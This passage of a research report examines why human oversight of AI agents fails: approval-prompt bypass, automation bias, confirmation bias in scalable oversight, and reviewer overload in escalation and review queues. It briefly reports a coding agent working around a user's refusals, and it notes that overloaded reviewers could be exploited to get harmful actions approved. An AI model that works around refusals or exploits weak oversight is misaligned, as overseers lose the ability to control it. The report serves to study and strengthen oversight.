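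Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% refer to all users or only to those with a rule, so the share of users who in effect let the agent run any shell command without approval is either 48% or about 24%. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission prompts. Stopping the prompts for one familiar test command gives up little oversight, provided that nobody tampers with the tests, but skipping all prompts gives up nearly all of it. The clearest measure of bypass is therefore the share of interactive sessions that start with the prompts off, which is 25%. Some of those sessions may have run in the isolated environments for which Anthropic recommends this mode, but the company doesn't say how many.

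Habituation explains these choices poorly, because a developer who writes a rule or starts a session in a special mode has noticed the prompts and decided to be rid of them. That fits both Herley's account and the idea of a compliance budget. Turning off the prompts is the easiest option because it needs no upkeep, but it offers no protection. A *sandbox*, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, needs configuring for each new thing the agent has to do, according to Anthropic's engineering report.

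Users also bypass approval prompts more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on an earlier Anthropic study, says that new users choose fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. The report suggests that users come to trust the agent, set it more ambitious tasks and benefit from improvements to the product. Some of that trust may be justified, but users who never look at what they approve would also become more confident as long as nothing went visibly wrong.

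Many people who stop answering prompts still keep some control over the agent. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave blanket approval but kept certain commands, passwords or sensitive code out of the agent's reach, and half of the survey respondents set limits before the agent started. These limits are workarounds of the kind Kirlappos calls shadow security. A well-chosen limit may protect more than a prompt that the developer would have approved anyway.

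Other people choose to be prompted and then approve most of what they are asked about. In another group of Yan's experiment, 35 participants wrote their own rules for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When they were then prompted about actions they had not requested, they approved 133 of 199 and refused the other third.

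### Why people send back plans

Claude Code can also draw up a plan and wait for the user's approval before it edits any code. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which is strong evidence that they don't simply approve whatever appears.

A plan suits what developers know and care about. It is written in ordinary language before the work begins and concerns the goal they set, so reading it feels like part of the main task. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A developer can spot the first three problems in a plan without knowing what any command does.

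Refusing a plan is also easier than refusing a command. *Choose a permission mode* describes a dialogue with the option "No, keep planning", after which the user tells the agent what to change. A plain "No" to a command interrupts the agent's work, and the agent may then try another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

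Developers can reject a plan without having found anything dangerous in it. They may choose "No, keep planning" because the plan has a serious mistake, because they prefer a different library, or because a good plan needs one more step. Plans probably also need changes far more often than commands do. Suppose that developers noticed 80% of the faults in both and never refused anything sound. With equal care, they would reject 39% of plans if about 49% needed changes, and 3% of commands if just under 4% were bad. The 13.6% catch rate suggests that 80% is much too high for commands, so developers probably do scrutinize plans and commands somewhat differently, but the rejection rates can't show how large the difference is.

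The people who review plans may also differ from those who answer permission prompts. Some developers ask for a plan because they want to discuss the work before it starts, while permission prompts in manual mode go to everyone who hasn't disabled or bypassed them. Anthropic's experiment also tested a dangerous command in a permission prompt rather than in a plan. Developers who send back two in five plans could be objecting to the design and still miss a line near the end that deletes a database.

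## Errors that reviewers miss even when they look

A developer who misses that line may still have read the whole plan. Suppose that four out of five reviewers read carefully and catch 70% of errors, while the fifth approves everything unread. If 100 errors are split evenly among the five, the careful reviewers miss 24 and the fifth misses 20, so more than half of the missed errors come from careful reviews.

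Lack of effort is therefore only one explanation for a missed error. A reviewer may also doubt an output but accept it anyway because they trust the machine more than themselves. This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation over other evidence or one's own judgment. Or the reviewer may be unable to judge the output independently, like the developer who read every line of a program in a language they had only just learned. These causes can overlap, since someone who trusts the machine will probably check less carefully.

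### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI system

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) studied deference using an error that was easy to find. Each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong, and the teachers could work out the fair grade from what was on the screen. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others that an algorithmic grading system had.

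In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right and the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was right and it deserved a 2. Each teacher saw one version and entered their own grade. The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points off.

| Proposed grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance, colleague's grade | Average distance, AI's grade |
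|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (677 teachers) | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (662 teachers) | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

For harsh grades, the averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' age, education, subject and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the remaining unfairness by 0.3 points, or 22%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 36%.

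For lenient grades, the label made no clear difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect. But when the researchers analysed both versions together, the AI label increased the unfairness significantly more for harsh grades than for lenient ones.

The AI label accounts for only a small part of the teachers' mistakes. Even when they thought a colleague had proposed the harsh grade, their grades were still 1.4 points away from the fair one on average. Some may have hurried, because the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey, whatever grade they gave. Others may have disagreed about what was fair, since several commented that they consider illness or family circumstances when grading. Random assignment should have spread these teachers evenly between the two labels, so they don't easily explain why the grades differed by label.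 But the AI label could have made teachers look less carefully, so the experiment doesn't fully separate deference from lack of effort.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh AI grade because they saw the system as competent and accountable. This explanation is less secure than the main result because the teachers rated the grader's competence only after entering their own grade, and on average they rated the AI system below the colleague in both versions. The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they do not support the idea that people comfortable with technology make better reviewers.

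### Doctors and a failing AI system

A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting worse. The researchers asked 48 physicians to classify heart sounds with the system's help, and lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. According to Mark Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), an essay on the trial, the doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) said unprompted that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said so.

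In the last stage the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer had to contradict it. The doctors' accuracy of 58% means that they went against it more often than not, though they still relied on it too much. At the start they relied on it too little. They would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted every suggestion, but they lost about nine percentage points by rejecting good advice.

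Professional radiologists also gave AI too little weight in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). They treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information, even though the two overlapped, and the predictions did not improve their performance on average. An organisation that tells all its reviewers to be more sceptical of AI could therefore make some of them perform worse.

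Deference explains the doctors' decline only to the extent that they would have classified the same sounds better alone. In the last stage, the researchers also deliberately mismatched what the doctors heard and saw, which may have made those cases harder. The trial tested a single skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and AI systems rarely fail so abruptly. Still, the doctors' reports suggest that an organisation shouldn't rely on individual reviewers to tell it when a system has deteriorated. A reviewer who never learns the correct diagnosis can notice a decline only by disagreeing with the AI more often, and may blame their own judgement for the disagreement. According to Neely, the researchers recommend that organisations look for patterns across thousands of decisions.

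### Forming an opinion first

*Cognitive forcing*, a common suggestion for reducing automation bias, requires reviewers to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. One group of doctors in the heart-sound trial worked this way and showed no sign of benefiting from it. In the last stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the doctors who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 doctors in total, chance may account for part of that difference.

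A simple calculation shows why an independent opinion may not be enough. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the AI is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| Reviewer's accuracy alone | How often they disagree with the AI | How often the reviewer is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 14% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 95% | 14% | 68% |

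A reviewer who is right 60% of the time should usually defer to the AI, because the AI is right in 86% of their disagreements. Reviewers who form an opinion first can see when they disagree with the AI, but they still have to know whose answer to trust. In the last stage of the heart-sound trial, the doctors would always have done better to trust themselves, but most had not noticed that the AI was failing. This doesn't explain why the doctors who formed an opinion first did worse than the others.

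*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* also reports that overall performance did not improve significantly when participants had to engage with the task before the system showed them anything, compared with when they saw the AI's advice from the start. This held whether participants could then ask for the AI's advice, could ask for a rating of how similar the faces were, or received advice only if their answer differed from the AI's.

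The people who asked for the AI's prediction were more likely to follow it than those who saw it automatically, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. People who didn't ask for the prediction did better than people who saw it when it was wrong, but worse when it was right. Whether hiding the prediction helps overall therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether following a wrong prediction does more harm than missing a right one.

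### When the AI system knows more than the reviewer

Research on *scalable oversight* looks for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a well-known 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The result seemed encouraging, but *Confirmation Bias*, a 2026 AAAI paper by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalysed the conversations and suggested a less encouraging explanation.

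On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Participants were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people deferred to the model only when they didn't know the answer themselves. The evidence is indirect, since harder questions may also lead to longer conversations. This pattern did not appear in questions about long stories, where nobody had time to read the whole text and few people could have known the answer beforehand.

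A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model's answers to the rest can improve the team's score without detecting any errors on the questions they don't know. Suppose the person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and the model is right on 70% of every kind of question. Together they get 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 76% right, six points more than the model alone. The whole gain comes from the questions the person knows, so if the model improves until it is right on 99% of those, the gain falls to 0.2 points.

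In the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The participants stated how confident they were in each, read an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI and stated their confidence a final time. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

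The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%. Accepting every answer from the model would have scored 75%. At 20 minutes per question, each participant did about 16 hours of research, and on average it did not help them do better than the model. After their research, participants became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less than when the model was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference.

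Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Several participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One said of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding no contradiction is a good reason for confidence only if the search would probably have turned one up. Suppose someone is 75% sure the AI is right, and 20 minutes of research would expose one wrong answer in ten. If they find nothing wrong, their confidence should rise only to 77%. If the research would expose half of all wrong answers, their confidence should rise to 86%. A layperson reading about surgery may be much closer to catching one error in ten but feel as if they would catch half.

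Paying people for correct answers did not solve the problem, though more effort might have helped. The extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes a second round in which the researchers offered all 39 participants $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. They too became more confident in the model's wrong answers after doing research. The researchers also gave the questions to ten people who saw no AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two of them got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the model's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held anyone back, but the top two scores show that a good researcher could find most of the answers online.

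Some errors are too hard for most reviewers to catch. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), over 420 online participants answered questions on subjects including science, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, got 68.9% right, while the participants' majority vote got 49.9%. The model was wrong and the participants were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Since the model got about 31% wrong, the participants would have corrected fewer than a third of its errors even if they had ignored its answers.

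The participants were not specialists, and experts would probably have corrected more. In one set of questions about deception, people were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the model was better at finding technical threats. But Xu and colleagues could not use the model's confidence to identify the questions that people would answer better. The best combination of human and AI answers reached 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the model alone.

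### Do explanations help or persuade?

If reviewers can't judge an answer by itself, an obvious remedy is to have the AI system explain it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on people who had finished secondary school but couldn't easily check the answers themselves. Each participant saw eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, four with correct AI answers and four with wrong ones, and earned $0.25 for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

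Each of the five groups had 25 participants. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the others also saw either the model's *reasoning trace* (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, or an explanation that argued both for and against it. The last column of this table is calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

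| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Explanation in favour | 75% | 58% |
| Explanation for and against | 68% | 47% |

Reasoning traces and one-sided explanations both made people accept many more right answers and slightly more wrong ones, so their judgements became somewhat more accurate overall. Palod and colleagues' conclusion that these aids persuade people without informing them is therefore stronger than their figures support. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with either the trace or the two-sided explanation, compared with 53.8% with the answer alone. But for a reviewer whose job is to stop errors, the share of wrong answers accepted (the last column) matters more, and only the two-sided explanation lowered it noticeably. Each percentage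 in that column is based on about 100 judgements, so chance could easily produce differences of five or six points.

The preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues also supports showing reviewers both sides. Half of the 192 participants read a language model's arguments for each of the two possible answers before questioning it. When the model's own answer was wrong, these participants were right more often than those who had not read the arguments. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they found no clear benefit across all questions.

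Showing reviewers alternative answers without arguing against either may help less. On questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's preferred answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

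Evidence that people can inspect may be more useful than an argument. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page, and they overwhelmingly named these as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the system also explained its verdict, people used the documents less but went back to them if the explanation seemed weak. Warren and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which people had to follow links to outside sources and did so only 22% to 28% of the time.

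In early trials of the same experiment, people had to decide whether the claim was true, with no time limit. They often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers asked them to judge the AI's verdict instead and gave them five minutes per claim. An organisation that wants an independent check might do the opposite and ask a doctor "What did the patient report?" instead of "Is this note correct?" This suggestion rests on only a handful of practice sessions, and people's opinions of what helped them do not show that they caught more errors.

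Reviewers can prefer formats that make errors harder to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people looked at AI reasoning in six formats, some of it with errors that the researchers had inserted. They preferred reasoning that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in simple step-by-step reasoning. They also mistook correct reasoning for faulty reasoning more often in the formats they preferred.

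An explanation may help mainly when the reader can check it, which would reconcile these results. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment, people could easily check a route that the AI had drawn. Palod and colleagues chose problems that most participants could not solve, so participants could verify little of a confident argument. Linking each sentence of a medical note to the matching part of the consultation would make the note easier to check, like the maze route, but would not help a doctor find something that the note left out.

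### Finding out why an error got through

Review records can identify some reviewers who did not try, such as someone who approves a 50-page report in 20 seconds or never opens the document that a summary depends on. A long review time is weaker evidence that someone did try, since the reviewer may have left the page open during lunch. Even a conscientious reviewer will spend little time on an output if they can't tell what to check.

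To separate the other causes, an organisation can give reviewers similar outputs with known errors and improve the conditions one step at a time. Reviewers first get enough time and no other tasks. Next, they also work out their own answer before seeing the AI's output. Finally, they also get better evidence. The following figures are invented.

| Conditions | Errors caught out of 20 | Likely obstacle removed | What to change |
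|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 4 | | |
| Enough time, no other tasks | 12 | Lack of effort or attention | Fewer or shorter checks, and paid time for them |
| Also without seeing the AI's answer first | 15 | Deference | Arguments against the output, and information on where the AI tends to fail |
| Also with better evidence | 18 | No way to judge the output | Supply that evidence with every output |

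The reviewers missed 16 errors in ordinary work. They could have caught eight of these with more time and attention, so a new explanation feature would be a poor first fix. If extra time had raised the number they caught only from four to five, telling them to be careful would have achieved almost nothing. The two errors they still missed at the end need a specialist, an automated test or a decision not to use the AI system for that task.

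The order of the steps affects the result, because extra time may also give people the confidence to disagree with the AI. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably try harder and may object to more outputs, both good and bad, so the set must include plenty of good ones. Errors should also be about equally common at each step, since people miss more when errors are rare. Each step needs different outputs, or reviewers will remember the answers, and the outputs must be similarly difficult across steps.

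In the third row, reviewers work without the AI's answer to test whether they defer to it. The heart-sound and face-matching experiments found no overall benefit from working this way, so they don't support requiring it of every reviewer all the time. If the AI is usually better than the reviewers, an organisation can instead send the cases where they disagree with it to someone more knowledgeable. This is practical only if the reviewers are fairly good, because a reviewer who is right 60% of the time would disagree with a 90% accurate AI in 42% of cases.

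A reviewer may also recognise an error and approve it anyway. Duke Health's *Comment*, a summary of an article on medical AI, lists four things that clinicians need for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. The tests above mainly concern knowledge and time. To find out whether reviewers have the authority and means to intervene, an organisation can ask them to record doubts separately from their decision. If a reviewer notes that a recommendation looks wrong and then accepts it, the organisation should ask what would have happened if they had refused.

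## How too many escalations make a system less safe

*Escalation* means sending an item to a person instead of letting it proceed automatically. Each escalation takes up some of the reviewer's attention, so an organisation that responds to missed errors by escalating more outputs may make its system less safe, even though this looks cautious. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this trade-off for coding agents. In the model, escalating more actions helps up to a point, after which further escalation increases the number of dangerous actions that get through.

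### A reviewer who becomes less reliable

An automated guard gives each action that the agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run immediately, and the guard escalates the rest to a reviewer. Lowering the threshold therefore means more escalations. The reviewer's reliability, *r*, is the chance that they stop a dangerous action when they see one. It is a catch rate that changes as the reviews add up:

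*r*(ℓ) = max(*r*ₘᵢₙ, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, including the current one. *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability starts to fall. The slope is how much reliability falls with each further review, and *r*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest it can reach.

Suppose that *C* is 25, the slope is 0.02 and *r*ₘᵢₙ is 0.2. The reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points per review, to 90% at the 30th and 50% at the 50th. It reaches 20% at the 65th review and stays there.

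A dangerous action can get through because the guard scores it too low and lets it run, or because the guard escalates it and a tired reviewer approves it. To see how the two add up, suppose the agent proposes 100 actions, and the ten with the highest scores include half of the dangerous ones, while the top 40 include 90%. Suppose also that the dangerous actions are evenly spaced among those the reviewer sees.

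| | Escalate 10 | Escalate 40 | Escalate all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's average reliability | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| Dangerous actions the guard lets run | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Dangerous actions the reviewer approves | 0% | 5% | 44% |
| Dangerous actions that get through | 50% | 15% | 44% |

Escalating all 100 actions sends the reviewer the last 10% of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer stops a little over half of these. But the 60 extra reviews also lower the reviewer's average reliability on the other 90%, from 94% to 56%. Of all the dangerous actions, the reviewer stops about 6% that would not otherwise have been escalated, but misses about 35% that they would otherwise have stopped. Someone who wants a harmful action approved could also exploit an overloaded reviewer.

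### What Turan found

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying a program to a test server. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, scored the rest. Turan simulated the reviewer with the formula, using the same slope and minimum as in the example above.

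| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | If the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, the best policy let some actions run without review. Turan also looked for the best threshold assuming a reviewer who never makes mistakes, treating a missed dangerous action as 5 or 50 times as bad as a needless escalation. Under those assumptions, the best policy was to escalate almost everything, because the guard could not reliably separate safe actions from dangerous ones. The case for escalating less therefore depends on how escalations affect the reviewer.

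Turan assumed the decline in reliability and did not measure it. Any model with a steep enough decline and a guard that ranks actions fairly well will have a best escalation rate below 100%. Turan acknowledges that the simulation isn't evidence that real reviewers behave this way, and proposes a study with people to measure the actual curve. Some decline is plausible, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. But the testers approved most dangerous commands even early on, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfectly reliable.

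Escalating 64% of actions isn't a sensible target for a real coding agent either. Turan deliberately chose difficult cases, and two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, so a guard that escalated only a few would have missed most of the dangerous ones. In ordinary use nearly all actions are harmless, so a guard of the same quality could probably escalate a much smaller share. People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in three roles, and it called 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one.

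### When reviewing everything is still best

If the agent proposes no more than 25 actions, the reviewer in the example can check them all at full reliability. Four fresh reviewers could do the same with 100 actions by taking 25 each.

Reviewing everything can also be best when reliability falls slowly. In the example, reliability fell by two percentage points per review. If it fell by less than about 0.4 points, checking all 100 actions would stop more dangerous ones than checking 40. Some real reviewers may decline more slowly than that. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of radiologists reading breast X-rays, in which the share of abnormal cases they caught fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. If a reviewer of agent actions declined steadily at that pace, they would stop 72% of the dangerous actions by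 reviewing all 100 and 68% by reviewing the top 40. But reading X-rays is a radiologist's main task, and a developer who is repeatedly interrupted by prompts may decline much faster.

The benefit of escalating fewer actions depends as much on the guard as on the reviewer. If the top 40 actions in the example included fewer than 59% of the dangerous ones, instead of 90%, the reviewer would stop more dangerous actions by checking everything. Even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, while no one reviews the actions that the guard lets run.

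The model also treats all dangerous actions as equally harmful. In the example, the guard lets 10% of them run. If these missed actions were on average more than about six times as harmful as the ones it catches, escalating everything would do less harm overall, even with a tired reviewer. An organisation therefore needs to know how harmful the actions its guard misses are, as well as how many it misses.

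Extra reviews do no damage in this model if they come last. A reviewer who checked the top 40 actions and then the other 60 would let through 12% of the dangerous ones, compared with 15% if they checked only the top 40. That is a small improvement for 60 more reviews. A reviewer with a stack of documents can work in this order, but a developer who has to answer each prompt in turn usually can't.

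The formula also leaves out one advantage of escalating less. Suppose ten of the 100 actions are dangerous and nine of those are in the top 40. A reviewer who sees all 100 gets one dangerous action in ten, while a reviewer who sees only the top 40 gets more than one in five. People miss rare targets more often (the low-prevalence effect), so the second reviewer might be more reliable even before either gets tired.

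### Systems that decide when to ask a person

Turan takes the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on *learning to defer*, in which an AI system learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. Most of these systems, though, treat the person as equally reliable all day.

Zhang and colleagues built FALCON, a system that decides whether a person or the AI handles each case and allows for changes in the person's accuracy as they work. It counts the cases the person has handled in a session. In the simulations used to train it, the person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. Handing over a case now makes the person less accurate later, so FALCON learns to account for both the difficulty of the case and the work the person has already done. The organisation chooses roughly what share of cases the person should get.

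The researchers compared FALCON with four earlier methods on a set of photographs, averaging accuracy over different divisions of the work between person and AI. When the simulated person tired quickly, falling from over 90% accuracy to under 50% within 80 cases, FALCON scored 72.4% and the best earlier method 67.4%. When the person stayed above 80% throughout, the scores were 79.6% and 78.8%. In these tests, dividing the work was better than leaving it all to the person or all to the AI only when the person tired. A middle setting was therefore best for much the same reason as in Turan's model. The evidence also has the same weakness as Turan's, because even the test based on the radiologists' decline used simulated people.

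Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, treat the number of cases each reviewer can handle as a fixed limit. Their system, DeCCaF, distributes suspected cases of bank fraud among a team of analysts and an AI model. It estimates how likely each analyst is to get each case right, giving more weight to the more expensive mistakes, then looks for the best way to distribute the whole batch within everyone's limits. Without such limits, an analyst who was better than everyone else at every case would receive all of them.

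In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. Each analyst was as reliable on the last case of the day as on the first, so the workload limits prevented overload without the system having to model it. Setting these limits requires some knowledge of when real analysts start to make more mistakes.

People also recover, which Turan's formula ignores and FALCON allows for only between sessions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who gets worse over the morning and feels refreshed after lunch. The paper's system adjusts how much work to send an expert based on whether their recent answers were right, without assuming in advance how their performance will change over time. In simulations, this worked better than ignoring such changes. But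 someone has to find out fairly soon whether the expert was right, and organisations often don't know whether a reviewer's approvals were correct.

Tired reviewers sometimes raise more false alarms instead of missing more problems. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop with 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Turan's formula covers only dangerous actions that a tired reviewer approves, so it wouldn't account for an increase in false alarms.

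### When outputs arrive faster than people can read them

Even reviewers who never tire have limited time. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that they can review outputs properly only if the number of outputs, multiplied by the time each one needs, is no greater than the time they have.

Suppose an output takes five minutes to check, so one reviewer can handle 12 an hour. If 15 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by three an hour. After five eight-hour days, 120 outputs are waiting, which is ten hours of checking. The organisation can let the backlog grow, hold back outputs, or have the reviewer spend less time on each. Keeping up with 15 an hour leaves four minutes per output, while 60 an hour leaves one minute and 600 leaves six seconds.

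At that point nobody is really checking, even if someone approves every output. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how approval can remain a formal requirement after reviewers stop basing it on an understanding of what they approve. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on the effects of milder time pressure on patent examiners, whose promotions reduce the hours they get for each application. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are on average less likely to be valid.

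Waiting times become a problem before the reviewer runs out of time altogether. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, treats escalations as a queue. If λ escalations arrive per hour, *m* reviewers can each handle μ per hour, and *P* is the chance that a new escalation has to wait, then the average wait is

*P* / (*m*μ − λ).

With one reviewer, *P* is λ/μ. The next table is for the reviewer who handles 12 escalations an hour, assuming that escalations arrive at random and that some take much longer than others.

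| Escalations per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| 12 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Raising escalations from nine to 11 an hour more than triples the wait for review. *SARC* concludes that an organisation has to choose its escalation threshold and number of reviewers together. Even if a reviewer currently has a quarter of the day free, a slightly more cautious threshold could leave agents idle for an hour at a time.

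The organisation also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. In an example from *SARC*, an agent needs approval for purchase orders of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses an order if no manager decides within ten minutes. For the reviewer in the table, the average wait would reach ten minutes at eight escalations an hour, so the system would refuse many sound orders that nobody had read. Approving them automatically would be worse for safety, because orders would go unchecked when the reviewer was busiest. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when escalations exceed it, slowing the work, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers.

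Adding reviewers may only postpone overload if the volume of work keeps growing. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, if the total reviewing work grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise fixed capacity delays overload by 2.6 years. Some institutions have instead limited how much people can submit. In 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, restricted each person to two submissions a month.

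Reviewers of AI-written code already show some signs of a backlog. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed agents' code changes in public software projects. The median time between a change arriving and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. The reviewers also approved more changes and wrote fewer comments. A growing backlog would explain the delay, but so would a shift in when agents submitted their changes. The reviewers may also have approved more and commented less because the agents' code improved.

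*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on records from a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of code changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

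For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that received a review with a comment rose from about 39 to about 65, slightly faster than the number of reviewers, while the number without one quadrupled, from 61 to 245. He and colleagues also found that the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. A comment is only a rough sign of care, since someone can read a change closely and have nothing to add.

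These figures look more like reviewers doing a fixed number of careful reviews, however many changes they receive, than like reviewers getting tired. A fixed limit could also make it a mistake to escalate everything. Suppose a reviewer properly examines 25 actions, approves the rest unread and can't tell in advance which ones deserve attention. With the guard from the earlier example, this reviewer would stop 25% of the dangerous actions if all 100 actions were escalated, and 56% if only the guard's top 40 were.

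The company saw no obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of approved changes, though reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects. AI reviewers had also taken over much of the checking, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Meta has gone further by approving some low-risk code changes without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the company's system has handled more than 535,000 changes, and suggests that shorter review times can keep low-risk changes from taking reviewers' attention away from riskier ones.

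## Designing review steps that fit the effort available

When an AI system produces more than its reviewers can check, some outputs go through unread. An organisation can decide in advance which ones, or leave the choice to whoever is trying to clear the queue. To plan ahead, it can count the checks it requires, measure how long a careful check takes, and estimate how much effort reviewers will sustain. It can then rank the items by expected harm and remove or automate the lowest-ranked checks until reviewers can carefully check the rest.

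### An effort budget for one team

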